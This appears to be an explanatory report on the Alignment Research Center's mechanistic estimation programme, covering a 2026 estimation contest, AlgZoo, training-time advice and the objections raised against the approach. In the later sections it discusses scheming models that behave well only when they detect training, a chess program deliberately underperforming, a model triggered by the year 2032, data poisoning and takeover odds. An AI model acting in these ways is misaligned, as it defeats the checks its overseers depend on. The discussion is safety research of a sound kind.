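In May 2026 ARC opened a public contest to improve on its algorithms for random MLPs, run with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. Each entry is a program that receives a network's weights and, within a fixed number of arithmetic operations, estimates the average output of every unit in the last layer. The score combines the squared error with the computation used. Entries may use sampling, although the organisers expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

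The example network had eight hidden layers of 256 units, but Phase 1, which ran until the end of July, used networks with 32 layers. Depth makes cumulant propagation harder because each layer's approximation errors carry over into the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $n$ is their width. For $K = 3$, going from 4 layers to 32 at width 256 would raise this bound by a factor of 512.

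Participants' reports suggest that sampling did well at this depth. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes an entry that began with covariance propagation, which tracks cumulants up to the second order. This did worse than plain Monte Carlo. The entrants then switched to an improved form of sampling that pairs each random input with its negative, and their score improved 23-fold. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that ran each network on a fixed, carefully spaced set of inputs instead of random ones. It scored 4.2 times better than the Monte Carlo reference, partly because the scoring rule rewards an entry for using less than its full budget. Its squared error was about 2.7 times lower than the reference's. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* describes a hybrid that sampled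 through the first 31 layers and treated only the last one analytically.

In Phase 2, the networks had 16 layers of 1,024 units, so $L/n$ was again 1/64, as in ARC's four-layer experiments. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that gave 75% of the weight to a form of covariance propagation and 25% to sampling, and reports an error about 25% below its baseline.

All of these figures come from networks that participants could test against during the contest. AIcrowd planned to rank the final entries on unseen networks and announce the results on 1 October 2026, but neither AIcrowd nor ARC appears to have published them by early October. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reported that Phase 1 was still being re-evaluated.

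The Phase 1 entries are evidence only about the methods people have found so far, so they do not refute the conjecture that a better mechanistic method exists. They are consistent with the open problems Wu and colleagues list. Nobody knows how to match sampling on random MLPs as the number of layers grows without limit, or as the required accuracy increases while the width stays fixed.

### Networks that have learned something

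An overseer needs estimates for trained networks, but cumulant propagation works well only for random ones. It assumes that low-order cumulants contain most of the information, and training can make this false. Suppose three units each output $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and training has made the third always equal the product of the first two. Every mean is zero and every pair is uncorrelated. An estimator that tracked only means and pairwise correlations might treat the units as independent and put the chance that all three are $+1$ at one in eight, when it is actually one in four. The third-order cumulant would reveal the pattern. But a trained network could contain a similar pattern among 100 units, and no estimator can track every cumulant up to the hundredth order.

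The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to give the estimator advice about which of these patterns to track, and to update that advice with every training step. It compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, since every network starts out random, and updating the advice would be the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the final layer of weights had been trained, but it had not solved even that case.

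The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows that even small trained networks are hard to explain. AlgZoo is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task. ARC has spent the most time on models that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest. For ARC, explaining such a model means producing a good mechanistic estimate of its accuracy.

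The smallest model ARC describes in detail has 10 weights and reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, so it only has to find the smaller one. It computes a score for each position and picks the position with the higher score. The difference between the scores is $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where the coefficients are positive and depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in. In four regions, the relative size of the coefficients guarantees the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the model can go wrong only when $x_0$ and $x_1$ are very close. From the geometry of these regions, ARC estimated an error rate of one in $2\pi \times 2{,}048$, or about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

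The next model has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. Checking every region separately would have taken too much work to count as a good explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. Their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC says it more or less understands this model.

ARC can describe part of what one small model does, but has so far been unable to turn that description into an estimate of the model's accuracy that competes with sampling. The model has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden units compute. One holds the largest number seen so far, ignoring the most recent. They used the same idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 units have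 many strong connections and are harder to separate. The errors in the researchers' approximations also grow as they move to more complicated units. ARC says it would consider it a major research breakthrough to produce an estimate for this model that competes with sampling.

Christiano says ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks. His assessment is harsher than AlgZoo's account of the 10-weight model, probably because he wants a method that works automatically and scales to large networks. ARC checked that model's regions one by one, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

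## Recording what a model learns while it is being trained

To handle trained networks, ARC proposes using advice, a record of the structure that a network has learned. ARC plans to extend this record at every training step. Random networks need no advice because they have no such structure, and the theory behind cumulant propagation covers only random networks. Wu and colleagues prove only that their estimates are good on average over random weights, as the width grows without limit. If the average squared error is one in a million, at most one random network in 10,000 can have a squared error above 0.01, but the proof gives no way to identify those networks. Gradient descent can easily reach a network that random sampling would practically never produce.

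### A budget and a body of advice

Since his return to ARC, Christiano has described the estimator as a family of algorithms, written

$$\mathbb{G}_m(X \mid \pi)$$

where $X$ is the quantity to estimate, $m$ is the amount of computation allowed and $\pi$ is the advice. When $X$ comes from a random network, $\pi$ can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion weights, ARC hopes for a single $\pi$ of roughly a trillion numbers. With that advice, the estimator should handle typical questions about the trained network as well as it handles random networks without any.

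The advice contains what the network has learned, and everything else must be computed within the budget $m$. In the earlier example of a circuit with 100 input bits, the advice would identify the 10 bits that matter, and the budget would go toward checking their combinations. A larger budget captures finer detail with the same advice, except on very specific questions. A question that takes 300 bits to state, such as how the model responds to one particular 300-bit password, may need about 300 more bits of advice.

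The Alignment Research Center states the training version of its matching sampling principle using two algorithms. A training algorithm $T$ turns a random seed $s$, which fixes the initial weights and the random choices of training data, into a set of weights. An explaining algorithm $E$ takes the same seed and produces the advice. $E$ may run for at most a constant multiple of $T$'s running time. The estimator must match sampling on average over seeds as well as contexts.

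An estimator can meet this requirement and still fail on an occasional training run. Because $E$ has the seed, it can follow every step of the training computation, including steps that leave no visible trace in the final weights.

### One training step

Return to the three units that output $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and suppose that training makes the third equal to the product of the other two only gradually. Call the outputs $a$, $b$ and $c$, and let $\kappa$ be the average of $abc$. As long as no two of the units are correlated, the chance that all three are $+1$ is

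$$P(a = b = c = 1) = \frac{1 + \kappa}{8}$$

At the start $\kappa$ is zero, and an estimator that treats the units as independent correctly returns 0.125. Then an update raises $\kappa$ to 0.04, which raises the true chance to 0.13, but the estimator still returns 0.125. About 20,000 test runs would be enough to notice the gap. The estimator cannot just adopt the measured value, because of the rule against extrapolating from samples, but the gap is a sign that $\pi$ is missing something. Once somebody finds the three-way pattern and adds "$\kappa = 0.04$" to $\pi$, the estimator returns 0.13. If the next update raises $\kappa$ to 0.06, only the number in $\pi$ has to change.

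Finding the pattern is much harder than recording it. A computer could check the 2.8 million or so groups of three in a layer of 256 units, but there are about $2.8 \times 10^{17}$ groups of ten. ARC hopes the update will narrow the search. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues for this using a simple kind of training, which tries random changes to the weights and keeps one that lowers the loss. Suppose training tries 1,000 changes before it finds a good one, and the explanation was adequate before the change. If the explanation needs a change no larger than the one to the model, a search of similar size should find it. Repeating this at every step would keep the explanation up to date with about as much computation as training uses. ARC thinks an argument that works for random changes would very plausibly extend to gradient descent. But it is a conjecture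 that the explanation never needs a larger change than the model, and ARC says only that it hasn't found a clear counterexample.

The table shows how much of the cycle anyone can carry out today.

| Step | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Change the weights | Gradient descent | Nothing |
| Estimate the new behaviour | Cumulant propagation for random networks | An estimator for trained networks in general |
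| Notice that the estimate is wrong | Test runs, for common behaviour | A method for behaviour too rare to sample |
| Find the structure responsible | Analysis by hand of very small models | An automatic method |
| Add it to $\pi$ | Tables of coefficients for one special kind of network | A general format |

That special kind of network has one very wide hidden layer, and training changes only the last layer of weights, $v$. Before its final activation function, the network computes

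$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x)$$

where $w_j$ holds the fixed input weights of hidden unit $j$ and $\sigma$ is the activation function. Cumulant propagation can fail here because a badly chosen $v$ can make the high-order cumulants larger than the low-order ones. The Alignment Research Center instead approximates $f$ by a polynomial in the inputs and uses the polynomial's coefficients as advice. If every $w_j$ has length 1, the coefficients of degree $d$ form a table

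$$T_d = c_d \sum_j v_j\, w_j^{\otimes d}$$

Here $w_j^{\otimes d}$ lists every product of $d$ entries of $w_j$, and $c_d$ is a constant that depends on $\sigma$. With 20 inputs, the table for degree 3 has 8,000 entries. When a training step changes $v$ by $\Delta v$, replacing $v$ with $\Delta v$ in the formula gives the change in the table. So ARC's belief that it can learn these tables alongside the network is reasonable.

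ARC has not finished working out how to turn the tables into an estimate. Each cumulant is an infinite sum over ways of combining copies of the tables, and brute force works only if the hidden layer is far larger than the input. The example also can't show that watching training is necessary, since anyone with the finished weights could calculate $T_d$ from the formula.

### Why there should be anything to record

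ARC expects suitable advice to exist because of a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who argues that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of pi, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason for any other result. If 3 made up 11% of the digits, they would expect somebody to be able to explain why, though perhaps not to prove it.

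The principle cannot cover every unlikely event, because some happen by luck. About 1,000 statements can be written in 10 bits, and if each had a 1% chance of being true, about 10 would be true. A coincidence needs a reason only if it is too unlikely to be one of these lucky cases. ARC regards a trained network's low loss as such a coincidence, because a random network would almost never achieve it.

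ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards. The circuit $C$ takes $3n$ bits and returns $3n$ bits. It has the property $P$ if no input that ends in $n$ zeros produces an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs of this kind, and if the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a chance of $2^{-n}$ of producing such an output. The probability that none of them does is then about

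$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}$$

For $n = 10$, this is about one in $10^{445}$. Some circuits do have the property. A circuit that flips every bit, for example, has it for the obvious reason that it turns every final zero into a one.

The conjecture is that an efficient algorithm $V$ can check such reasons. $V$ receives a circuit and a string of advice. For every circuit with property $P$, some advice of reasonable length (at most polynomial in the size of the circuit) must make $V$ accept. For 99% of random circuits, no advice may make $V$ accept. Replacing 99% with 100% would require a short proof for every circuit with the property. This is equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false. With 99%, $V$ can accept a circuit that only has a good chance of having the property. For example, if a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and seems to scramble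 the rest at random, it has about a 37% chance of having $P$, and $V$ may have to accept it.

ARC first tried a simpler coincidence, a circuit that returns 1 for every input. It dropped this version partly because $V$ could decide without any advice by sampling a few random inputs and accepting if the circuit returned 1 for all of them. ARC wants to avoid relying on sampling. With reversible circuits, violations of $P$ can be too rare for sampling to find. ARC admits that someone may still find a trick that makes the present version true for an uninteresting reason. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that a slightly weakened version implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, given a plausible extra assumption.

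Mathematics provides some evidence for the principle, since mathematicians have explained many surprising facts informally long before anyone could prove them. The Hadamard conjecture is a possible counterexample. Consider square grids of $+1$s and $-1$s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. The conjecture is that such a grid exists for every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but researchers at ARC looked for a simple explanation and found none. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, wrote that this left ARC more or less committed to the view that the conjecture is false or has an explanation that everyone has missed.

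A proof of ARC's conjecture would not show how to find the advice. The advice could also be very long, since polynomial length allows for the square of the circuit's size, which is $10^{24}$ numbers for a trillion weights. ARC believes that the conjecture holds with advice about as long as the circuit itself, but has not proved that either. A refutation could matter more than a proof, because ARC says it might then lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction.

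### What form the advice could take

The general format for advice is an open question. In his overview for the Alignment Research Center, Winer suggests that advice should be a kind of compression. He starts from Kolmogorov complexity, written $K(x)$, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the string $x$. A very short program can print a million zeros, but the shortest program for a typical random string is not much shorter than the string itself.

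Any unusual property that is easy to describe lowers a string's complexity. Suppose that one string in 1,024 has the property. We can then describe the property and give the string's position in the list of all strings that have it, which takes 10 fewer bits than writing out the string. A network with an unusually low loss therefore has a shorter description than its raw weights. But knowing the network's position in such a list would not help anyone estimate what the network does.

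Winer prefers a related idea called sophistication, which separates structure from randomness. Informally, it is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which $x$ is a typical member. Take a string of 1,000 bits whose first half is random and whose second half copies the first. Its Kolmogorov complexity is a little over 500 bits, because any program that outputs the string has to contain the random half. Its sophistication is tiny, because "the second half repeats the first" describes the set, and the 500 random bits only pick out one member. A completely random string also has low sophistication, because it is a typical member of the set of all strings, which a short program can specify.

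For a neural network, the advice would describe a narrower set of networks in which the trained one looks typical. An estimator that works on average over that set should then work on the trained network, just as cumulant propagation works on a typical random network. Winer describes this as an attempt to turn worst-case problems into average-case ones.

Neither quantity is computable, because computing it would require trying every program with no time limit. The time-bounded version $K^t(x)$ is restricted to programs that finish within $t$ steps, and sophistication has a similar version. Both time-bounded versions can be computed in principle by trying all the programs, but this would take far too long for anything the size of a network. So these quantities help define good advice but don't provide a practical way to find it.

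Winer uses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, to show why time matters. AlphaZero had no training set, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely determine its weights. Together these give a very short description of the weights, but an estimator would have to repeat the whole of training to use it. A longer program that already contained some common patterns of play might produce the weights faster. Winer suggests that the advice might consist of a series of such programs, each longer and faster than the last.

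AlphaZero is an unusually simple case, because the equivalent recipe for a language model would have to include the training text, which can take up more space than the weights. Winer calls many of his thoughts on this subject half-baked and says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. He thinks finding good toy examples would be a big success and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

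### What such an overseer would know

If the cycle worked, every fact the network learned would also be added to the advice. The Alignment Research Center's scientific example is the refrigerant. If a model had learned enough chemistry to predict the damage to ozone, the advice would have given the estimator the same chemistry, and the estimated probability of a catastrophe would rise when the model proposed the compound. The same should hold for rules of thumb, such as which kind of move to consider in a given Go position. Winer thinks an overseer could probably extract all such facts from the training process and so become epistemically competitive with the model.

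The people in charge would see a number go up, perhaps without knowing why, but they would not learn any chemistry. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gave the example of a chess program that sometimes decides not to play well. Without ever reporting that the program wasn't trying, the estimator would give it a lower chance of winning those games, because the explanation would include whatever makes trying affect the result.

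So the overseer would have accurate answers to well-defined numerical questions. This is narrower than the conversation with a truthful reporter that the SmartVault's owner wanted, but it may be enough to reject a harmful plan. It also avoids one cause of the human simulator, because the right answer to how often a program wins doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

### How structure might escape the record

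If a training algorithm wrote a readable program and then obfuscated it, the explaining algorithm could copy the program before it was obfuscated. Gradient descent never produces a readable version, so ARC needs a different argument for ordinary training. The initial weights are random, and an estimator for random networks already handles them. Training then changes the weights in many small steps, each computed from known data by known arithmetic. If the advice is complete before a step, it only needs to be extended to cover what that step adds. On this argument, nothing could be hidden at the start of training unless somebody put it into the initial weights.

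The training data could still introduce a program that nobody can read. A supplier might obfuscate a program elsewhere and then train a network to imitate its outputs. Every update would be visible, but the readable program would never appear in the training run. In an overview for the Alignment Research Center, Winer assumes that the world producing the data has not been optimised to fool anyone, except in cases of data poisoning, where somebody plants harmful examples. A developer would have to control the source of the data as well as watch the training.

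A long series of small changes could also build a mechanism that has no effect until one last connection completes it. That last step would change the network's behaviour abruptly while barely changing the weights. The estimator could account for the jump if the advice already described the unconnected parts. But an explaining algorithm that had recorded only structure that affected the current output would have to work out the whole mechanism at once.

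Evidence from real networks on this point is limited. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on how data shapes what networks learn, describes models as largely unorganised at first and gradually gaining structure. It cites a 2023 study by Neel Nanda and colleagues of a small network that learned to add numbers on a circular scale, like hours on a clock. For a long time the network was right only about sums from its training set, and then its accuracy on new sums rose sharply. Measurements of its internal state showed that the general method had been forming gradually before the rise.

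This is encouraging, because a sudden change in behaviour did not require a sudden change in structure. But Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method from the finished network and then looked for it in earlier versions. ARC's explaining algorithm would have to record the method as it formed, with no finished version to compare it with. Their network also learned only one kind of sum, while a language model may learn thousands of things at once.

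A model builds some structure only while it runs, so that structure never appears in a training update. ARC illustrates this with the Game of Life. Its rules fit into perhaps 200 bits, but explaining a pattern in its behaviour may require describing a particular arrangement of 250 cells. A search scaled only to the size of the rules would miss that arrangement. ARC answers that such arrangements matter only if they appear often enough in the simulation. An algorithm that uses as much computation to look for them as the model uses to simulate random cells should find them about as quickly as they appear. Part of the explanation therefore depends on the computation used to run the model as well as the computation used to train it.

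The problem is greater when a model can write programs or train another model. Matolcsi points out that an explanation of the new system's behavior may then have to rely on its goals, just as we expect a shop to have food because its staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. If the explanation for the camera footage is that the vault's AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond, it fits equally well whether or not the diamond is there. Christiano agrees that an AI would be uncertain whether a system it built was aligned. He says that ARC's plan can't guarantee the alignment of all later systems, and that an AI that builds other systems would need good alignment methods, just as human developers do.

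A more ordinary difficulty is that nobody may have recorded the model's training. Matolcsi imagined ARC taking a finished method to a company that was still adapting a base model from 2024. He thought ARC's position was that this could make the plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. A company that had kept the code, data and random seed could repeat the original run and record it this time, if its hardware reproduced every step exactly. That would cost about as much as the first run. Someone who received only the weights from a supplier could not repeat the run.

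### Deciding what to explain

ARC has directed readers of its blog to a series of posts in which Matolcsi described obstacles he saw in its plans. One of his main concerns was capacity allocation, or how the search for explanations should divide its limited computation among parts of a model's behaviour. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. A better explanation would derive both from gravity. If the search rewarded better explanations, it might use all its computation rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model hasn't learned, and never reach the part of the model that plans to deceive.

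When Matolcsi was at ARC, researchers hoped that a suitable loss function would make these choices automatically. One reply to his posts compared this with ordinary training. Gradient descent produces models that are good at both memorising facts and deriving them from general rules, even though nobody specifies which facts to memorise and which to derive. A search run in parallel with gradient descent might make the same choices.

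Matolcsi was not convinced by this. He could understand why training finds a productive model of the world if it roughly prefers simple models that fit the evidence. But that preference doesn't exclude scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to pursue other aims later. The search for explanations would need its own preference, one that reliably picked out scheming, even when scheming didn't affect the model's performance, and ignored countless other irrelevant details. He couldn't see where such a preference would come from.

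In 2026 Christiano replied that the plan had changed and no longer seemed to need this kind of capacity allocation. The earlier estimator used advice chosen to explain a particular quantity. The current plan is to learn advice that explains the model as a whole, and to use the budget $m$ to handle the unimportant details. The advice would contain the model's separate facts about apples and the Moon in whatever form the model had learned them. Christiano says there is still a choice about what to represent when the estimator has to learn facts about real data.

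He also gave up the idea that some logical facts could be accepted without explanation, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. ARC had once expected to do this, which made Matolcsi's worry about scheming more serious because it was unclear why an estimator shouldn't also accept "the model tells the truth" without explanation. ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system, so if a model behaves well in tests, the estimator would have to derive that from the model's workings.

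This answers the worry about capacity better than the one about scheming. A model that behaves well because it detects that it is in training must in effect check for this on every training input. The check affects its behaviour each time, so an explanation of its good behaviour should include it. But what the model would do if the check came out negative may have no effect during training. If that happened on one input in $10^{12}$, an estimator that ignored the possibility would have an average squared error of about $10^{-24}$, far too small to guide a search based on average error. ARC therefore depends on the explanation capturing the whole mechanism, including the parts that hardly ever run. Christiano describes the new answers as bolder and easier to falsify than the old ones, but he doesn't claim that Matolcsi would find them more comforting.

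### Whether this trains a second model

Some people ask whether the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is just training a second model that it knows to be honest. Winer, writing for ARC, grants that this is "very loosely correct", because the advice may be as large as the original network, a learning process produces it, and nobody can read it. He adds that developers would still have to train an ordinary network, chosen for its performance, and would probably use the estimator to align that network and then deploy the network.

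The comparison is a fair challenge, because ELK began with the difficulty of training an honest reporter. The main difference is that a reporter can give any answer that training rewards, while the estimator is supposed to use a fixed calculation to combine its learned advice with the model's weights, so that it gets an answer right only by tracing the causes of that answer. How much protection this gives depends on what "mechanistic" means, which ARC has not fully defined.

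False advice would also be a problem, because the estimator cannot check all of it. The Alignment Research Center considers a training algorithm that tries many sets of random weights and keeps the one whose average output is furthest from the value expected from its structure. The explaining algorithm can observe this search and record that the weights are an extreme case. The estimator has to accept this without proof, because the weights alone don't provide a short one. Requiring advice that the estimator could check would multiply its running time by about the number of weights, which could be a trillion for a large model.

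ARC accepts advice that the estimator cannot check, because the guarantee would come from the explaining algorithm that produces the advice. If somebody proved that this algorithm produces accurate advice on average over training runs, nobody would need to check each piece. That seems right, but the approach then depends on an algorithm that doesn't exist yet for trained networks.

A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked why a model that games its tests wouldn't learn to game the explanation too. Christiano answered that a model can behave exactly like an honest model in training, so no loss based on that behaviour can separate the two. A loss based on how the model works could penalise it for what its reasoning would lead it to do elsewhere. There is no method to test yet, but he said that ARC would still have to test any proposed method against a model that was trying to get a low loss, or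 was planning to take over.

### What it would cost

If finding the advice takes as long as training the model, the developer pays twice as much for training. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this a small price for avoiding catastrophe. But the formal statement allows any constant multiple, so an explaining algorithm that took 100 times as long as training would also satisfy it. Developers in a competitive market are unlikely to pay that much. Christiano says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

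The work would also have to start with pretraining, where language models get most of their abilities by learning to predict the next word of a text. Matolcsi noted that ARC would have to explain why a model predicts text well. The explanation would have to be general enough that a short further search could adapt it to explain whatever the model later did as an assistant. He accepted that this was possible in theory, because a short period of further training can turn the model's general abilities into specific ones, but he still found it very daunting.

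A reader objected that the plan seemed to rely on P = NP, the claim that every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Christiano replied that the two are not really related. ARC needs to be able to find an explanation with about as much computation as it took to find the behaviour, and training a large model already involves an enormous search. It doesn't need to find explanations quickly for every possible program.

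ARC argued in an earlier post that failure here might point to a deeper problem. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor can predict the results of both honest plans and plans that tamper with the camera, but no efficient procedure can tell the two kinds apart. Then even perfect labels would not be enough to train an honest reporter. ARC suggested that it would be misleading to call this a problem of eliciting the model's knowledge, because in a sense the model wouldn't know that it was tampering. ARC had neither a strong argument that this can't happen nor a convincing example in which it does.

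### The odds

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives separate odds for the parts of the plan. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He gives less than a 50% chance that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding it. He takes some hope from mathematicians, who have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them the same way. But gradient descent finds much more complicated phenomena than the ones people could discover.

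Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. These goals include finding explanations automatically and efficiently for models trained on real-world data. The explanations would also have to yield estimates that sampling cannot provide. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years, including its less ambitious uses, would cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

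Matolcsi reported in 2025 that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success. He left because his own estimate was close to zero. He acknowledged that this might sound overconfident, and he thought the research had a decent chance of producing some useful practical technique anyway. Outsiders have little basis for choosing between these estimates, which are personal judgements about an algorithm nobody has written. Christiano thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. He also says that explaining the small AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

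## Applying the estimates to real inputs and real harms

AlgZoo's models read random numbers, so their weights and the known rule for generating those numbers determine their accuracy. A language model's inputs come from people, and its weights don't determine how many will ask for help with homework and how many for relationship advice. Winer, who gives this example in his overview for the Alignment Research Center, says a developer has to measure this. Even with a full explanation of a language model's computation, an estimator would therefore need facts about the world to produce a number useful to an overseer.

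### Facts with no explanation inside the model

An empirical regularity is a fact about the data that can only be learned by observation, not derived from the computation. Matolcsi's example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which continues "Barack" with "Obama". A full explanation would include the 2008 election and the history before it, none of which is in the network. The estimator has to take it as given that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in the training text.

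Matolcsi asked what would stop an estimator from taking far too much as given. A model's good behavior whenever a tester asks for it is also an observed pattern. An estimator that took this pattern as given could not distinguish a well-behaved model from one that behaves well in tests because this helps it gain power later. The estimator would have to explain this pattern by its causes while still taking "Barack Obama" as given, and Matolcsi saw no way to define the difference. While working at ARC, he noticed that people often put off their hardest questions until someone had solved this one.

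Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC doesn't need a dividing line, only a preference for simpler facts. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" is simple, because a tiny part of a network's weights is enough to store it. But "Model $M$ always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as $M$ itself, because nobody can state it without specifying $M$. ARC would instead look for a large collection of simple facts about the data, and derive $M$'s behaviour from those facts and $M$'s weights. Some data, such as a table that pairs each input with a random output, has no simpler description, so the estimator would have to store it whole. But Christiano expects any model capable of serious misbehaviour to contain machinery for planning, memory and inference, and thinks the model's behaviour will follow from how that machinery works.

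This reply also requires ARC to describe the data without mentioning the model. Otherwise the estimator, which already holds $M$'s weights, could refer to $M$ in a few bits, and "$M$ behaves well" would be a very short statement. Christiano says he wants to keep learning about the data separate from analysing the model. He adds that this isn't ARC's main focus now, and that ARC can test it only once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

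A chess program playing a particular opponent is one such setting. If losing its queen makes the program 96.2% less likely to win, the estimator should predict that figure from the rules and the two programs, and do so more accurately than playing out games would. ARC can't excuse a failure to do this by calling the figure an empirical regularity.

In a discussion with Matolcsi, an ARC researcher conceded that no realistic use of the method could avoid empirical regularities. A developer might try to make every question purely computational by having one network generate realistic prompts from random numbers and another judge whether each response was catastrophic. How often the judge objects would then be a precise mathematical question. But the developer would have to train the prompt generator on real text, and explaining its outputs would raise the same problem.

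### Sampling the world and analysing the model

ARC's rule against extrapolating from samples applies only to the model. Winer accepts sampling as a way to learn about the world because he assumes that nothing has optimised the world to fool anyone. His simplest example combines this knowledge of the world with knowledge of the model.

Suppose each input is a single number $x$ from a normal distribution with a known variance $\sigma^2$ and an unknown mean $\mu$. We have $T$ samples and want the average of some function $f(x)$, which stands for the model. We could run the model on every sample and average the results, which gives a mean squared error of $\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]/T$. Or we could use the samples only to estimate the mean of $x$, as $\bar{x}$, and then calculate

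$$g(\bar{x}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{N}(\bar{x},\,\sigma^2)}[f(x)]$$

from the workings of $f$. The estimate $\bar{x}$ has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2/T$, and the slope of $g$ determines how much of that error reaches the answer. When $T$ is large,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(\bar{x}) - g(\mu))^2\big] \approx g'(\mu)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{T} = \rho^2\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]}{T}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $x$ and $f(x)$. Both errors shrink as $1/T$, but the second has the better constant, because $\rho^2$ is at most 1.

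The size of the improvement depends on $f$. With $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, $\rho^2$ is about 0.73 if $f$ is a single ReLU, a modest gain. If $f$ is 1 when $x$ exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, $\rho^2$ is about 1/69 and the true average is 0.00135. With 10,000 samples, the first method is then typically wrong by about 0.00037 and the second by about 0.00004. The second does better because every sample helps to locate the mean, whereas only about 13 of the 10,000 exceed 3.

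The gain comes from knowing that the distribution is normal. If $x$ instead followed a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance but fatter tails, the true chance of exceeding 3 would be about 0.0072. Sampling would approach that figure as $T$ grew, but the second method would stay near 0.00135 however many samples it had.

Real prompts would need a far richer description than a normal distribution. Winer suggests passing normally distributed noise through a generative network whose parameters the developer infers from the samples. He says ARC has spent very little time on concrete versions of this problem, although in recent months the problem has come to look like a series of bounded technical questions.

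### Knowledge that is not in the weights

A model can also use facts it first receives while running. Suppose a user pastes a laboratory report into the prompt, and the report says that a new refrigerant breaks down ozone. In the matching sampling principle, the estimator receives the same context as the model, so it can follow the report through the computation. Nobody needs to have recorded the fact during training, because the advice only has to cover how the model reads and uses such reports.

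Tools are harder, because the prompt doesn't contain what they will return. Matolcsi pointed out that when a model solves problems by running code and searching the web, its success depends on whether the code interpreter works and what the web contains. When he was at ARC, the answer was that an explanation needed to contain only as much information about these things as the model has. He found this confusing, because an explanation limited to the model's beliefs would seem to show why the model *expects* to succeed, while ARC wanted to explain why it actually succeeds.

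Christiano's newer answer is that the estimator should explain the actual success, and should learn whatever facts about the environment it needs to do so, such as that typing an expression into a calculator gives an accurate result. The estimator would learn these facts much as other networks learn, by reducing its prediction error, but it would predict intermediate quantities instead of raw data. The model learned about the world only by reducing its loss. Christiano therefore argues that an estimator that learned everything needed to predict that loss would know at least as much about the world as the model could.

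That argument covers what the model learned in training. If the model reads a web page published after training, the estimator also needs access to the page, or it has to treat the page's contents as uncertain. A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked whether the plan would work for models that keep learning after deployment. For those models, the developer would presumably have to keep extending the advice as long as the model kept changing.

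ARC promises less when a model hires people or builds another AI, because an overseer that knows what the model knows will be just as unsure as the model about how those people or that AI will behave. The overseer could catch a model that builds a helper to steal the diamond, but might not catch a model that carelessly builds a dangerous one.

### The probability of a catastrophe

The estimator also needs a quantity to estimate, and ARC's main candidate is the probability that the model causes a catastrophe. *Low probability estimation in language models* covers cases in which $C$, the test for catastrophic outputs introduced earlier, would flag a model too rarely for random sampling to detect. A developer who could estimate this probability could add it to the loss, so that training would lower both the probability of catastrophe and the task error.

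Very rare failures matter because they may become common later. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If one training input in a million suggested that year, the measured failure rate would be at most one in a million, but in 2032 almost every input would suggest it.

The test $C$ doesn't have to be quick. If a developer had a test that was both quick and reliable, they could use it to block bad actions. ARC therefore often assumed a reliable test that was too slow to run on every action, for example a weaker but trusted model that takes a very long time to evaluate each action.

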